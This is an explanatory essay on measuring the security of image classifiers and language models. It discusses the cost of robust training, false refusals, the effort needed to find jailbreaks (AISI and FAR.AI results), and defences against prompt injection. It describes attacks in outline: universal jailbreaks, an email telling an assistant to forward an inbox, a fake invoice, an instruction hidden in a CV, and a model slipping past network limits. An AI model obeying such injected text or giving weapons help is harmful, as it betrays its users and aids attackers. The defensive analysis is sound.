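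As with a slightly rotated photo, a change that few people notice can also count as a very large one. Suppose that a colour photo 224 pixels high has a sharp vertical edge between a black area and a white one. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel changes 224 pixels from one extreme to the other. Each pixel has three colour values, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the alteration has a length of

√(224 × 3) ≈ 26

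Hardly anyone would notice the move, but it is 13 times as long as the longest alteration in the certified results for randomized smoothing.

A supporter of the standard rules can reply that small changes make a useful minimum test. If an attacker's real options T include all the small changes in S, then

max over S of L(x) ≤ max over T of L(x)

A classifier that fails against small changes will also fail against an attacker with more freedom. Testing against small changes can therefore give good reason to reject a classifier, but not to trust one.

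Gilmer and colleagues also want researchers to state who moves first and whether the game repeats. If the attacker has to settle on a method before the defender builds the model, that method produces a static distribution the defender can sample for training. If the attacker can study the finished model, no such distribution exists. A spam filter falls in between, because its developers can update it after each new wave of spam. The filter may not need to withstand every possible message on the first day, as long as its developers can respond before much harm occurs, but a defence against an attack that could do irreversible damage has to work the first time.

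### Which texts should count?

A permitted set is even harder to define for language. A small change to a photo of a cat leaves it a photo of a cat, so developers can reasonably require the classifier's answer to stay the same. But "pay the invoice" and "don't pay the invoice" differ by one word, and an assistant should treat them differently.

A developer could define the worst case by considering only changes to a request that preserve its meaning, such as swapping words for synonyms. If 20 words in the request have five synonyms each, the attacker has 6²⁰ possible versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. This set is large but well defined. However, someone attempting a jailbreak has no reason to stay close to any particular wording. He can hide the request in a story, translate it or spread it over several messages.

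At the other extreme, the developer could assume that an attacker may use any text of up to 100 tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ such texts. This set includes every short attack, but it is too large to search exhaustively. The developer would also need a rule for deciding which of the model's answers were harmful.

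Developers and testers often define the worst case by what the attacker obtains rather than by what he types. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a safeguard from Anthropic in which separate programs monitor a language model's conversations. Its testers tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak (a method that works on many different harmful requests) that would get the model to answer all eight of their target questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

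The research organisation FAR.AI uses a different definition in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as biological weapons. A method that worked on seven out of eight requests would meet that standard but fall short of Anthropic's target. Seven answers that helped an attacker could still be very dangerous, so a claim that a model has no universal jailbreak means little unless it states the definition used.

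### What robust training costs

In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network's error rate was 11.02 percentage points higher than an ordinary network's on unaltered photos, but 46.34 points lower on attacked ones. If a share s of all photos comes from attackers and every mistake costs the same, the two networks do equally well when

(1 − s) × 11.02 = s × 46.34

which gives s ≈ 0.19. On these figures, adversarial training reduces the total number of mistakes only if attackers supply at least 19% of the photos. If a mistake under attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about 0.24%, or one photo in 420.

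A developer who adopts a worst-case objective therefore still needs a rough idea of how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about the stop sign, doubting that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny alterations but is worse at recognizing ordinary signs.

The loss in accuracy can be much smaller than 11 points, and probably is for the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench ranking.

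### False refusals and extra computing

Safeguards on language models can also err by refusing harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. With so few extra refusals, sampling error alone means the true increase could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

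The 2026 version refuses 0.05% of requests from real users. It saves computing by monitoring every conversation with a very simple classifier and using a larger one, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, as a second stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the computing overhead as 3.5% relative to the previous generation of classifiers, whereas the 23.7% was relative to the language model itself. If the new classifiers need 3.5% as much computing as the old ones, and the old ones still added 23.7%, the new ones add less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

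Even a very low refusal rate affects many people when a service is large. A service that refuses 0.05% of a billion daily requests makes 500,000 refusals a day. If one request in a million is dangerous, at most 1,000 of those refusals are correct and at least 499,000 are mistakes. But a mistaken refusal may waste only a few seconds. At 10p each, 499,000 of them would cost about £50,000 a day, which could be a good price for blocking even one request that would have led to a serious attack.

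Mistaken refusals probably mainly affect people with a legitimate interest in a sensitive subject, such as biologists. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, suggests that kinds of misuse that few harmless requests resemble may be easier to block without hindering useful work. A low refusal rate for one subject may therefore not carry over to another, such as computer security, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions.

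### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can never settle when a defender should stop adding protection.

Suppose an expert says a password needs at least 12 characters to be safe. To prove the expert wrong, someone would have to find a shorter password that is safe. But nobody can observe that a password is safe, because one that has survived until now might fail tomorrow. Herley had used a password of six lower-case characters at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but this does not refute the expert's claim. A single break-in could, however, refute the claim that 12 characters are enough.

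Lists of security measures tend to grow because new attacks give reasons to add measures, while no possible observation gives a reason to remove one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. For 100 accounts with random 40-bit passwords, the user has to remember 4,000 bits, plus about 525 more for which password belongs to which account, which is equivalent to memorizing the first 1,362 digits of π. Separate passwords are sufficient to stop a breach at one site from exposing accounts at the others, but experts treated them as necessary and ended up asking for something almost impossible.

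Mathematical proofs do not remove the difficulty. A proof that a cipher is secure assumes that attackers cannot do certain things, and a successful attack would reveal a mistake in that assumption. But proving that a security measure is necessary requires assuming that attackers can do certain things, such as steal a site's file of scrambled passwords, and nothing will ever reveal the mistake if no attacker can.

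A more modest claim, that a measure improves security, is also hard to refute. A measure may make no visible difference until an attack occurs, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. Some attacks are so rare that even a large comparison can be inconclusive. Suppose an attack affects one user in a million each year and a measure halves the risk. Among ten million users without the measure and ten million with it, researchers could expect ten victims and five in a year, a difference that chance could easily produce. They would need about five years of data, with 50 victims and 25, to be reasonably confident that the measure worked.

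Herley proposes stating in advance when a measure should make a visible difference. An expert could replace the general statement that long passwords improve security with a prediction that, when a site's password file leaks, accounts with long passwords will suffer fewer thefts in the following year. If they do not, the claim is wrong.

Herley also argues that people who reject risk analysis because nobody knows the probabilities of attacks still rely on subjective judgment. Without testable claims, they have to judge which assumptions about attackers are plausible. He cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice to ordinary users mattered most.

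*Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more hopeful, arguing that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's philosophy and mathematical theorems do in Imre Lakatos's. This fits claims that a defence is sufficient fairly well. Each time researchers broke a defence for image classifiers, they refuted a definite claim and learned something about what a better defence would need. But such a counterexample can only show that a defence is too weak, so it does not help a defender find unnecessary measures.

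The lack of a stopping point also matters to regulators. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, shortly after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic made the model available worldwide again on July 1, after dealing with that jailbreak. A developer can fix one known weakness, but a rule that a model must have no universal jailbreak would be much stricter, because AISI had found one in every system it had tested by December 2025. Even if AISI found none in a future model, the model might still have one.

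### Effort instead of time

A defender can decide when to stop adding protections by estimating how much effort an attack would take. A system is secure enough, even if it can be broken, when breaking it would take more effort than the gain is worth to the attacker.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed using effort in security the way engineers use time in reliability. Time is a reasonable measure for a pump, which can fail whenever it is running, but a computer system that nobody attacks may run forever without a deliberate breach, however weak it is. Effort can include money, working hours and skill. It also covers attacks in which the system's running time is irrelevant, such as bribing an employee or planting a flaw before the system is in use.

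If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the system's security can be written as

R(e) = P(E > e)

If R(10 hours) is 0.7, for example, the system has a 70% chance of withstanding an attacker who spends ten hours on it. This figure does not depend on how many people attack. To predict breaches per year, the defender would also need to know how much effort attackers will spend each year, which Littlewood and colleagues considered harder to estimate and left aside.

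One of their examples shows why the mathematics of accidents may not carry over. An attacker knows that a system has n possible passwords and tries them at random, never repeating one. After m failures, the chance that the next guess succeeds is

1 ÷ (n − m)

If an attacker tries 1,000 equally likely passwords without repeating any, the chance that the next guess succeeds is 0.1% at the start and 1% after 900 wrong guesses. For accidental software faults, engineers often assume that the chance of failure stays constant, so a long run without failures is reassuring. With password guessing, each wrong guess brings the attacker closer to success, and he could even sell his list of wrong passwords to someone else.

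Littlewood and colleagues expected attackers to invent new methods and abandon those that had stopped working, so the distribution of attacks would never stabilize. They considered their proposal tentative and recommended starting with systems that needed only modest security, because these would have enough breaches to study. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) described two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and rewards.

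### The price of a jailbreak

Testers of language models have recently begun to publish figures of this kind. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on the earlier system for requests about biological weapons. Experts had to develop a new method for the later system, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

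FAR.AI measured effort in dollars. In July 2026, it combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts, and tried them on four models:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

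These measurements are more informative than saying that every model is vulnerable, because they show that safeguards can make an attacker's work much harder. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and concluded that resistance depended mostly on how much a company had invested in safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same kind of testing, also attributes the fortyfold improvement to targeted investment.

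But the effort needed to find a jailbreak may be much greater than the effort needed to use it. If an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people copy it, the average effort is about 25 seconds per person. The ten-minute result came from a technique that someone else had already published. Littlewood and colleagues noted in 1993 that some weaknesses would allow many further breaches with little effort after the first. A company can reduce the problem by detecting and fixing published jailbreaks quickly, but it cannot fix copies of a model that users have already downloaded.

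An attacker can also choose among models. If several could give the same dangerous help, the effort required depends on the least protected one. FAR.AI spent $14,200 on another model without success, but that made no difference to anyone satisfied with Grok 4.5. Attacks also take more than hours of expert work. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes AISI's testers using an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. A count of the testers' hours would leave out the computing and the work of writing the algorithm.

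The effort needed can also fall very quickly as attackers get better tools. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with a median cost of $429 and time of 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time, for $168 and in 15.4 hours. A company that had tested such a network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen no successful attacks and could not have predicted either cost.

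AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no people were defending the network, so real attacks might cost much more. An official at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Even so, a measurement of effort soon goes out of date unless it is reported with the tools the attacker had.

AISI accepts that safeguards will not prevent all misuse, but argues that they can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving defenders time to prepare. On this view, a safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to defeat is worth having, even though a determined group could easily put in that work.

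### Assuming that the attack succeeds

A defender can also limit what the attacker can do after breaking through, on the assumption that he will. The NCSC recommended this approach for prompt injection in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it as if the site's owner had written it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

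Language models do not separate instructions from data in this way. A developer's instructions and an outsider's email both reach the model as tokens, and the model predicts what comes next from all of them together. Developers can mark the email as untrusted or train the model to ignore instructions in it, which makes attacks harder. But David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely. He is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

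David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them for the outsider's benefit. If a model can be confused, its owner should assume that an attacker who can give it text to read can use any tool it controls. He therefore recommends limiting the model's actions with ordinary software that follows fixed rules. He also repeats a principle from an online discussion, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, a stranger cannot send messages from a user's account, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to either.

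This makes the worst case much easier to define. Nobody can list all the texts that might mislead a model, but developers can list what the software lets it do. If A is the set of permitted actions, including combinations of them, then

max over texts x of L(x) ≤ max over a in A of L(a)

If an assistant can make payments of any size from an account containing £2 million, a successful injection could lose all of it. If the bank limits the assistant to £200 a day, the largest loss is £73,000 a year, whatever the attacker writes and however often he succeeds. The claim that losses can't exceed this cap is also easy to test in Herley's sense, because a single payment above the limit would refute it.

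### Plans that an email cannot change

David C cites a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, and a later paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that sets out designs for different kinds of task. One approach is to fix the plan before the system reads anything untrusted. Suppose that a user asks an assistant to find a builder's invoice and pay it, and that an attacker has sent an email telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to him. The system could handle the request like this:

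1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan: find the invoice, read the amount and account number, then make the payment.
2. A second model reads the emails. It has no tools and can only return the amount and account number.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and rejects any other action.

The attacker's email may confuse the second model, but that model cannot forward anything, and the plan has no step for doing so.

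A fixed plan doesn't stop the attacker from changing the values that go into it. If he sends a fake invoice with his own account number, the software will follow the plan and pay him. So the software also needs to record where each value came from. It could then refuse to pay an account whose number came from an email unless the number was already on the user's list of suppliers or the user approved it.

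Restrictions like these make a system less useful. An assistant with a fixed plan cannot easily handle a request such as "read my email and do whatever needs doing", because the right actions depend on text it must not trust. In the experiment by Narisetty and colleagues, an agent under attack completed far fewer tasks with Progent's rules in place. Users who are repeatedly asked for approval may also start clicking "yes" without reading the details.

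The restrictions can have gaps too. If an assistant is allowed to open web pages but not send messages, an attacker could still make it request a web address that contains the user's private data, which the site's owner would then receive. The designers of AISI's network test meant the attacking models to break into machines on the outer edge first, but according to Help Net Security, a mistake in the router's configuration let a model disguise its connections as internal ones and reach protected services directly. A short list of permitted actions is easier to check than all possible texts, but somebody still has to check that the software enforces it. David C also recommends logging the system's actions, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may reveal them.

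Limiting actions doesn't help when the attacker wants something that the system is supposed to provide. In one of David C's examples, a recruiter uses a language model to judge whether job applicants meet the requirements, and an applicant hides an instruction in his CV to approve him. The model needs no special privileges to do this, because approving applicants is its job. A jailbreak for weapons instructions is similar, since the answer itself does the harm. Here the owner can have a person check important decisions, or use a separate program to check the model's answers and accept some false refusals. David C suggests that a language model may not be suitable for the task if the remaining risk is too high.
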